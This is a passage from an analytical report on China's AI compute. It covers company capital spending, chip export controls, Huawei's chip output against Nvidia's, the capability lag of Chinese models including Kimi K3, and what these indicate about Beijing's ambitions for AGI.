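Still, ChinaTalk had suggested that a radical centralisation of resources would be a sign of change, and clusters are now about a hundred times the size the ministry had in mind. Sceptics have lost their best physical evidence, which was the lack of large clusters. The new clusters are only slight evidence for the opposite view, because their builders have many other uses for them.

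### What the companies spend

In February 2025 Alibaba pledged more than 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, more than it had spent in the previous ten years. This is still the most quoted figure for Chinese spending. Alibaba is now spending well ahead of that pace. Its capital spending was 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion in the third, according to Rao (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* ("Alibaba's third-quarter capital spending reaches 50.477 billion yuan"). Together, those two quarters come to nearly a third of the pledge. Part of the increase went on higher component prices rather than more machines, as Alibaba acknowledged in the results quoted in Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

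The table compares the companies' spending for 2026, converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate Alibaba used. The American figures are the companies' own guidance, collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Company | Capital spending in 2026 (billion dollars) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | Guidance |
| Google | 195–205 | Guidance |
| Microsoft | 170 | Guidance |
| Meta | 135–145 | Guidance |
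| ByteDance | up to 70 | Press reports of a plan |
| Tencent | about 38 | Third-quarter payments, times four |
| Alibaba | about 35 | Second and third quarters, times two |

The figures in the Chinese rows are rough. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a private company, and its figure comes from unnamed sources. In May, Feng (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that ByteDance had raised its 2026 budget by at least a quarter (*ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). By September the company was considering spending up to $70 billion, more than double its 2025 total, and perhaps $100 billion in 2027, according to Bloomberg reports cited by Ding (2026) in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* ("Banks rush to lend to ByteDance").

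Tencent paid out 63.6 billion yuan in the third quarter, 257% more than a year earlier, according to Wallstreetcn's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026) ("Alibaba and Tencent send the same signal"). Four times that amount probably overstates its annual spending, since the company called its prepayments in the second and third quarters abnormally high. The headline of JRJ's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026) uses a different measure and gives Tencent and Alibaba's combined spending in one quarter as 131.9 billion yuan, which implies about 81 billion for Tencent.

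If the figures are taken at face value, the four American companies are outspending the three Chinese ones by about five to one. Without ByteDance, the ratio would be ten to one. Alibaba has doubled its rate of spending since its pledge, but Amazon has nearly tripled its 2024 spending of $77.8 billion, so Alibaba has fallen further behind.

The three state telecoms companies are also shifting their spending to AI. Citi analysts estimate that AI infrastructure will take about 37% of the companies' capital spending in 2026 and 60% in 2027, and that their combined data-centre capacity will grow from 12.3 gigawatts in 2026 to 20.5 in 2028. *China Mobile's US$75 billion 2027 procurement plan signals a seismic shift* (Li, 2026) reports that China Mobile, the largest of the three, plans to spend over 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) on AI computing in 2027 and expects its capacity to double in each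 of the next two years. *China Mobile Plans 2027 Computing Outlay Above 100 Billion Yuan* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company plans seven very large parks and began building three of them in 2026, which should provide 1.5 gigawatts. This is a big shift for a state company, but $15 billion is less than Amazon spends in a month.

### Shares of computing power and electricity

What a country can do with AI depends more on the stock of chips it can use than on its spending in one year. In *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a July 2026 conversation with Mallaby, ChinaTalk founder Jordan Schneider put the rest of the world's AI computing power at 10–13 times China's, which gives China about 7–9% of the world total. The ratio covers both chip production and access to cloud computing, and Schneider expects it to last another five years.

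China's official figure for AI computing power was 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to National Business Daily. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. If the figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, it equals the theoretical output of about 2.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. The figure measures capacity at full speed, so it counts idle chips as much as busy ones.

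China has the advantage in electricity. Its National Energy Administration reported in January 2026 that the country had used about 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025. That is about a third of the world's electricity and more than twice American consumption. China added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity that year, according to Jeremy Wallace in the DigiChina forum, and its factories can make 1,000 gigawatts of panels annually. Solar panels produce a fraction of their rated power on average, but China Mobile's three parks need 1.5 gigawatts. Individual towns may lack grid connections, but a national shortage of power can't explain why Chinese companies spend less.

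### Why Chinese companies spend less

ChinaTalk's debate contains the strongest version of the argument that China's spending shows a lack of belief in AGI. The sceptic says that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000 chips each. But the chips were spread across small, often underused clusters, and no investor came forward to combine them. The sceptic concludes that China lacked belief in AGI, not chips.

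This is stronger evidence about the state than about the companies. The chips belonged to many separate owners, and Alibaba could not have collected them from city governments even if Eddie Wu had been certain of AGI by 2027. The central government might have been able to but didn't try, which is fair evidence that the top political leaders had no crash programme for AGI in 2024. An earlier state AI "megaproject" also supports this conclusion, since it spent only $300 million across dozens of research projects.

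A shortage of chips better explains the companies' spending in 2026. In November, Wu told investors that changing rules on computing power around the world might lead Alibaba to cut its long-term building targets and overall investment plan, Rao reports. In *Alibaba Cloud*, the markets blogger Sean (2026) puts the target at 20 gigawatts and says it may shrink until Alibaba's own chips are ready. If Alibaba were holding back because it doubted AI, new export rules would have made little difference to its plans. Executives often blame regulators for bad news, but Tencent's large prepayments also suggest that it is trying to secure supplies before they run out. Schneider also bases his forecast on chip supply, counting the factories and tools that make chips.

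A shortage of capital is a good explanation for start-ups but a poor one for the giants. As of early 2025, Zhipu had raised $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent, and Moonshot $1 billion from Alibaba, while Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI. DeepSeek's founder complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns. But when ByteDance asked banks for $20 billion in 2026, they offered over $30 billion, and it borrowed $29.6 billion (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*). The interest rate was lower than on its previous loan. Alibaba sold shares to raise HK$80 billion, all of it for AI.

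Chinese companies also earn less from AI. Schneider guessed that a laboratory like Zhipu or MiniMax made about $150 million in a year, which he called "truly pathetic". No lender would finance a $50 billion data centre on that, whatever the founder believed about AGI. ByteDance, by contrast, made a profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, slightly down because of AI spending, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. At that rate, $70 billion is more than a year and a half of profit, so ByteDance is betting heavily on AI relative to what it can afford.

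Even so, ByteDance may not be betting on AGI soon. Its co-founder Zhang Yiming told staff that the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier, but not before 2029 or 2030, according to unnamed sources in JRJ's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026) ("ByteDance reportedly plans to invest up to $70 billion"). Someone who expected AGI in 2027, and thought the first company to build it would win everything, would be unlikely to accept that timetable. Zhang might expect AGI later, or think that second place is good enough.

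Alibaba and Tencent also talk about their data centres as an ordinary investment. Alibaba expects its spending to peak in 2027 and early 2028, and Wu thinks it can earn back what it spends on computing power within three years. Tencent expects to stay near its current peak through 2027 and then spend less, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). These plans are weak evidence that the two companies' executives don't expect an intelligence explosion in 2028. Executives who did would probably want more computing power that year, but Tencent also thinks the same equipment will be far cheaper by then, so it could buy more while spending less.

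High American spending is just as ambiguous as evidence of belief in AGI. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes demand for AI as "hot", and Amazon would build data centres for paying customers even if nobody there expected AGI. If American spending overstates American belief, the gap between American and Chinese spending must also overstate the gap in belief.

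The rival explanations do make different predictions, and some of these can already be checked.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief in AGI | Owners with plenty of chips and credit leave them unused or scatter them across small clusters | Fits the state in 2024, but not ByteDance in 2026 |
| Chip shortage | Companies cut plans when export rules tighten and spend more when domestic supply grows | Alibaba has warned of cuts; the growth in supply is still a forecast |
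| Weak capital markets | Laboratories that could get chips cannot raise the money to buy them | Fits start-ups in early 2025, but not ByteDance or Alibaba |
| Low revenue | Spending follows sales and profits | Fits the start-ups; ByteDance is going well beyond its profits |

A better test will come in 2028, if Alibaba's own chips arrive in quantity as planned. If Alibaba and Tencent then buy fewer chips while American companies keep buying more, a chip shortage will no longer explain the difference, and disbelief in AGI or low revenue will become more likely explanations. The comparison has to use computing power rather than spending, because a company could spend less and still buy more machines if prices fell.

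## Domestic AI chips under export controls

Companies such as Alibaba are short of chips mainly because American export controls keep the best foreign chips out of China and Chinese factories can't make enough good ones to replace them. Since 2025 the Chinese government has added to the shortage by discouraging companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that the US government allows.

The state also spends heavily on making chips at home, but China would want its own chips even if it were not racing towards AGI. Its reluctance to buy foreign chips is better evidence, and suggests that it is not racing.

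### What an AI chip needs

AI chips do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. Designing their circuits is the first step in making them, and the one where China depends least on others, although many of its designers use American design software. The telecoms company Huawei designs the Ascend series, and Alibaba, Baidu and the chip company Cambricon design their own chips. But manufacturing limits what these companies can design. For the Ascend 950, its main AI chip of 2026, Huawei shrank each of the two pieces of silicon that do the computing from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, according to the research group Epoch AI. Larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect, and Huawei probably expected too many defects from its Chinese manufacturer.

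That manufacturer is SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. It fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half the density of Nvidia's newest chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. American and allied controls stop SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it prints each layer in several passes on older ones, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

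The best AI chips have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the computing circuits, to keep those circuits from sitting idle while data arrives. Nvidia buys HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is about two generations behind and made very little HBM before 2026. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

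Huawei has responded by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR probably uses slower memory, closer to the kind in phones. This is fast enough for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but not for writing the answer, which requires the chip to read the model from memory repeatedly. Huawei saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT, which can do both.

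Packaging joins the computing circuits and the memory into one device. Specialists disagree about how much of a problem packaging is for China. *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, by the market researcher TrendForce, lists TSMC's packaging method among the technologies that China can barely get. Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength, because Chinese firms have assembled the world's chips for decades and can still import most of the tools needed. Both can be right, because these firms, despite their advantages, have not yet shown that they can package very large AI chips in huge numbers.

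Finally, programmers need software to run their models on the chip. Nvidia's software, CUDA, has had years of corrections from the most demanding AI laboratories. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

### Washington's controls and Beijing's reluctance

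The US cut Huawei off from advanced chip technology in 2019 over national-security concerns, as The Daily Upside's *Huawei’s Chip Plans* notes. Controls on China as a whole began in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The department added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the trend since 2022 as tightening "in fits and starts".

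The stops and starts were most obvious with the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to stay within the limits. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later. By then Beijing had its own objections and urged technology companies to avoid the H20, according to TrendForce. In September the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had ordered the biggest companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders. InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia* says Chinese authorities accused Nvidia of breaking the anti-monopoly law at about the same time.

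In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Nvidia was to route the chips through the US so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Few arrived at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Technopolis News reports that China was refusing most deliveries. American reluctance doesn't explain the low number, because Kessler had been pressing staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

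Beijing relented slightly in August and began granting import licences case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. American licences let each company buy up to about 100,000, but they must keep most of them outside the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200-generation chips in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

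This opening lasted about three months, until a new American rule took effect on 19 November. The rule is aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "super intelligence" as the administration does, to mean AI in general.

The rule has these main parts:

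- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for American companies.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.
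- The rule formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, fewer chips than the Chinese industry ministry wanted for a single project in 2023. Eddie Wu was probably referring to these rules when he warned that Alibaba might cut its building targets.

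In the same week, Colette Kress, Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company no longer ships H200-generation chips to China. The newer Blackwell chips were already banned. As of December 2026, Chinese companies therefore have almost no legal way to buy or rent more of Nvidia's best chips.

### How the state supports domestic chips

The best-known tool is the national chip fund, which buys stakes in Chinese chip companies. Its third phase, registered in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. That is a lot of money for factories and equipment, but it has to cover the whole chip industry for years, and ByteDance alone may spend more in 2026.

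The state also steers customers to Chinese chips. The industry ministry has put AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon on the list of products that public bodies may buy, according to the consultancy ChoZan's *China AI Chips*. The power discounts in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have a similar purpose, since Chinese chips generally use more electricity for the same work.

Guaranteed customers can also help improve the chips' software. Epoch AI describes how a laboratory that has to use Ascend chips finds faults that Huawei can then fix for everyone. Nvidia improved CUDA in the same way. Every Nvidia H200 that Beijing lets in gives a laboratory less reason to use Huawei's CANN software. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

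These policies have changed who sells chips in China. Chinese companies had 41% of the market in 2025, according to data from the research firm IDC reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that their share of the high-end market will be nearly 90% in 2026. But because Nvidia has mostly left the market, Chinese companies can gain share even if China's computing power doesn't grow.

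The five-year plan outline goes further than any of these measures, promising "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in core technologies. This wording is far stronger than the "explore" it uses for general AI. But the Party's proposals for the plan applied the phrase to integrated circuits in general rather than AI chips specifically, and also to machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. China depends on foreign suppliers for all of these, or fears it might.

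### Estimates of output in 2026

Published figures for China's chip output in 2026 range from 750,000 to 5 million, mostly because they cover different sets of chips. The lowest, in Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, counts only Huawei's newest chips. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* counts high-end chips from all Chinese companies. The highest, which ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million* attributes to an expert hosted by Deutsche Bank, may include much simpler chips.

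Two American think tanks compare computing power. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations deliberately assumed very high output to show that even this would not be enough. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that expresses Huawei's output as an equivalent number of B300s, one of Nvidia's best current chips. Epoch AI equates nearly seven Ascend 950s with one B300, which would put that estimate at 0.4 to 1.1 million Ascend chips.

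| Source | What it counts | Output in 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry World House | Huawei's newest chips | 750,000 | Under 1% of US competitors' computing power |
| Hudson Institute, citing the Institute for Progress | Huawei | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 1–2% of US computing power |
| Epoch AI | Huawei | 1.5 million | Under 4% of Nvidia's computing power, 6% at most |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Huawei, high assumption | 2 million | 4% of Nvidia's computing power |
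| DIGITIMES | All Chinese high-end chips | 2.1 million | About 13% of the world market |
| ProPakistani, citing an expert hosted by Deutsche Bank | All Chinese chips | 5 million | None given |

The figures for past years are almost as uncertain. IDC counted 812,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025, but the analysts at SemiAnalysis had expected only 200,000 to 300,000, according to the news site Tom's Hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations had assumed 800,000 for that year, which it called double the highest public estimate. IDC's count was close to that assumption, but by the council's figures, 800,000 chips would still give Huawei only 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

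Huawei's rivals shipped far fewer AI chips in 2025. Alibaba's chip subsidiary shipped about 265,000, and Baidu's chip subsidiary and Cambricon shipped about 116,000 each. Cambricon reportedly wants to more than triple its output in 2026, but it has to compete for SMIC's limited capacity, according to TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025).

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips seems the best for Huawei. It adds up the chips that each source of memory could support, and it matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The match gives the estimate only limited support, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a press report of Huawei's own plans. Revenue can be used as a rough check. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI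 chip revenue*. If the average price is the same as in 2025, that would be about 1.3 million chips.

### Huawei's output against a year of Nvidia's

Comparing the two companies means multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each, and then by the share of that performance customers can use in practice. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 break down as follows. The value for the 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, is inferred from its total.

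| Chip | Memory | Number | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 0.59 on average | 880,000 |

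Nvidia should make 5.9 million chips in the same year, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s. On paper, Huawei would therefore supply 3.8% as much as Nvidia.

Epoch AI thinks Huawei's weaker software lowers its chips' real performance, but doesn't say by how much. If Huawei's customers got 70% of the real performance that Nvidia's customers get from chips with the same performance on paper, Huawei's output would be equivalent to about 620,000 H100s. That is 2.7% of Nvidia's output, or about ten days of its production.

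Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Assumption | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million chips, 70% usable | 2.7% |
| Usable share of 50% | 1.9% |
| Usable share of 100% | 3.8% |
| 2 million chips of the same average quality | 3.6% |
| No chips with foreign HBM | 1.5% |
| Only chips with Chinese HBM | 0.4% |

Memory makes the biggest difference to Huawei's computing power. More than two-fifths of the 2026 total depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the company stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it infers the amounts from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. The performance of each chip is much less uncertain because Huawei publishes the specifications.

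Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory speed than on arithmetic. Memory speed can matter more because a chip generating an answer often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts Huawei at 1.4% of Nvidia's output by memory speed in 2026, compared with about 0.5% by arithmetic.

Huawei will probably stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the Epoch AI report. The Ascend 960 goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's 2024 B200 is the 970, due in late 2028. After that, Huawei's main hope is LogicFolding, which stacks computing circuits on top of each other and should reach Ascend chips in 2030. Epoch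 AI roughly calculates that even if China's memory industry grows extremely fast, Huawei could make at most 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

Some forecasts sound far more optimistic. The investment bank Bernstein expects Chinese chip output to exceed Chinese demand by 2028, at $91 billion against $88 billion, according to Aigazine. But these figures measure dollar value, and Chinese companies could spend their whole chip budget on Chinese chips in 2028 and still have far less computing power than American companies that spent the same amount.

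### What chip policy shows about belief

The chip fund is almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders believe about AGI. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, and the American measures against Huawei in 2019 gave it another reason to want its own chips. Regardless of AGI, China needs chips for phones, cars, telecoms networks and weapons.

Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 is more informative. An H200 has the same computing power as an H100, so if ByteDance and Tencent had each imported 100,000, together they would have gained nearly a quarter as much computing power as Huawei produces in a year. Someone who expected AGI in 2027 or 2028, and thought it vital to get there first, would have wanted those chips immediately. Beijing instead delayed most of them to protect a domestic chip industry that will probably still be years behind in 2030. This policy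 makes sense if the competition lasts well into the 2030s, or if coming first doesn't matter much.

There are other explanations. Washington had banned the H20 and allowed it again within three months, so Chinese leaders had good reason to fear another reversal. By November the H200 was no longer available either. A leader who expected AGI in 2032 might refuse the H200 so that China would not depend on Nvidia when AGI arrived.

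The refusal also hurt Chinese laboratories less than it seems, because they could use Nvidia chips abroad. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in foreign data centres. Even so, the refusal is fairly good evidence that the top political leaders were not running a crash programme for AGI in the first half of 2026.

Company heads made a different choice, preferring Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Gao (2026) reports in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* that many executives were switching to Chinese suppliers in July 2026. By then, however, they had little choice. Their preference for Nvidia shows that they wanted the best computing power available, which they would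 need for ordinary AI services as well as for AGI.

Huawei's phone production may provide a better test in a few years. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, and their chips need the same class of SMIC process as its AI chips. A government that expected AGI soon could order SMIC to put AI chips first. That would do little for Huawei in 2026, because it doesn't have enough memory to make more AI chips, but Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028. If SMIC's capacity then becomes the main limit on AI chip production and phones still take a large part of it, it will be hard to argue that Chinese leaders are racing for AGI.

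## Chinese models and AI adoption measured against the 2030 goal

China has less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power, but its best models are only about half a year behind the best American ones. Whether this puts China on course to lead the world by 2030 depends on what "lead" means. The 2017 plan's only numerical targets are for the size of the industry, and China may have already met the one for 2030. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, puts the core industries of the "intelligent economy" at more than 1 trillion yuan, the plan's 2030 target for the core AI industry. The two categories may not match, and a large industry can still have second-rate technology.

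In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), R. David Edelman of MIT, a former technology adviser in the Obama White House, argues that power comes from spreading AI through the economy. He thinks having the most capable model, which is what Americans usually mean by leading in AI, is the wrong goal. China could do very well by Edelman's standard without ever having the best model.

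### How many months behind

The clearest measure of the capability gap is how many months pass before a Chinese model matches an American one. On Epoch AI's independent index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, every model to take the lead since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Tests in 2026 suggest a slightly shorter lag. In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four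 months since January. Although this figure compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the US, it is a useful guide because the strongest open models in mid-2026 were Chinese.

These estimates depend on how the analyst defines the lag. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that two models rarely have exactly the same score, so the analyst has to pick the nearest American model above or below the Chinese one, or fit trend lines to both countries' models. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute placed DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking ability between that of GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Counting back from April 2026, the lag was eight months measured against GPT-5 and five against Opus 4.5, with the true figure somewhere in between.

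Press reports often give the gap as a percentage instead, which is much less useful. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), published in April, cites a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. The gap can't have tripled between April and May, so the methods must differ.

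A percentage also depends on how hard the tests are. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and three American models, in per cent, show how much:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
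| ExploitBench (building cyberattacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The mathematics test is now too easy to separate the models. GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench. PortBench is the only private test of the five, so developers can't train their models on its questions. Z.ai ranked its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test.

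CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to be ahead. But it used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests (scores were 5–10% lower without it) and reproduced some of the company's published results. Its estimates of the lag are also close to Epoch AI's.

### Models the public cannot use

Rankings of publicly available models can understate the American lead because American laboratories hold back some of their strongest models. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Without it, the best American ExploitBench score in the table would be 41% instead of 57%.

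Holding models back also distorts the lag in months. The correction is simple:

real lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

Each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose an American laboratory uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese laboratory releases its model one month after finishing it. If the Chinese model comes out six months after the American one, the real lag is nine months. Outsiders rarely know these delays, but Chinese companies probably wait less, because a model that is already behind loses its value quickly.

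The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the lag has fallen but that "the months are denser now", because American models improve more in each one.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, later that month. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model in the world. It uses only 104 billion of them for each piece of text it processes, according to its technical description, *Kimi K3*. This "mixture of experts" design saves a lot of computing, but a computer running the model still has to store all the parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than a personal computer has.

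K3 ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of benchmarks, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. thezvi estimates that it is at least four months behind the leaders, and probably six, and suspects that it does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

Its results in cybersecurity support that suspicion. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

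An updated version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October. It was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Its score of 46 to 47 is lower than K3's 57, probably because the index has become harder.

In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) warns that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). EconoTimes reports that Z.ai's next model, due in November, may not come out until 2027. The American rule against renting chips to Chinese companies took effect that same month, so it will mostly affect the models of 2027.

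### Why Chinese companies give their models away

Open weights help Chinese companies reach customers abroad who would not otherwise trust them. A bank in Europe can run K3 on its own servers, so Moonshot can't see its data or cut off its access. Price matters even more. Edelman told Brookings that American companies privately admit they are uncomfortable with Chinese open models but use them anyway, because they cost about 5% as much as American ones. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article about a Mozilla report, also calls Chinese models drastically cheaper.

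Releasing models for download also helps companies that are short of chips, because users then supply the computing power themselves. Z.ai, for example, could not serve the whole world from its own data centres. It gives up little revenue by releasing its models, since it earned only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI.

The state encourages the practice. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". But his next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) concludes that the central government has not decided how to balance the two. Beijing's city government was less reserved, celebrating K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) two days after the model's release.

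China's lead in making open models is much better established than its share of their use, which is hard to measure because companies that run a model on their own machines don't have to report it. Download counts don't show how much a model is used after it is downloaded, so an abandoned experiment counts the same as a product with a million customers. In September 2025 CAISI described a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models, but found that DeepSeek still trailed American developers in adoption.

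The open releases show only that Beijing didn't consider these particular models decisive, not that it isn't racing for AGI. A government that expected a decisive technology would be unlikely to let companies post it online, but it could still allow the release of K3. American laboratories already had better models, so China gave its main rival very little.

### Signs of a more closed approach

Beijing became more protective of its best models in the second half of 2026. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to these models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). American models such as Mythos had made officials more concerned about protecting Chinese technology.

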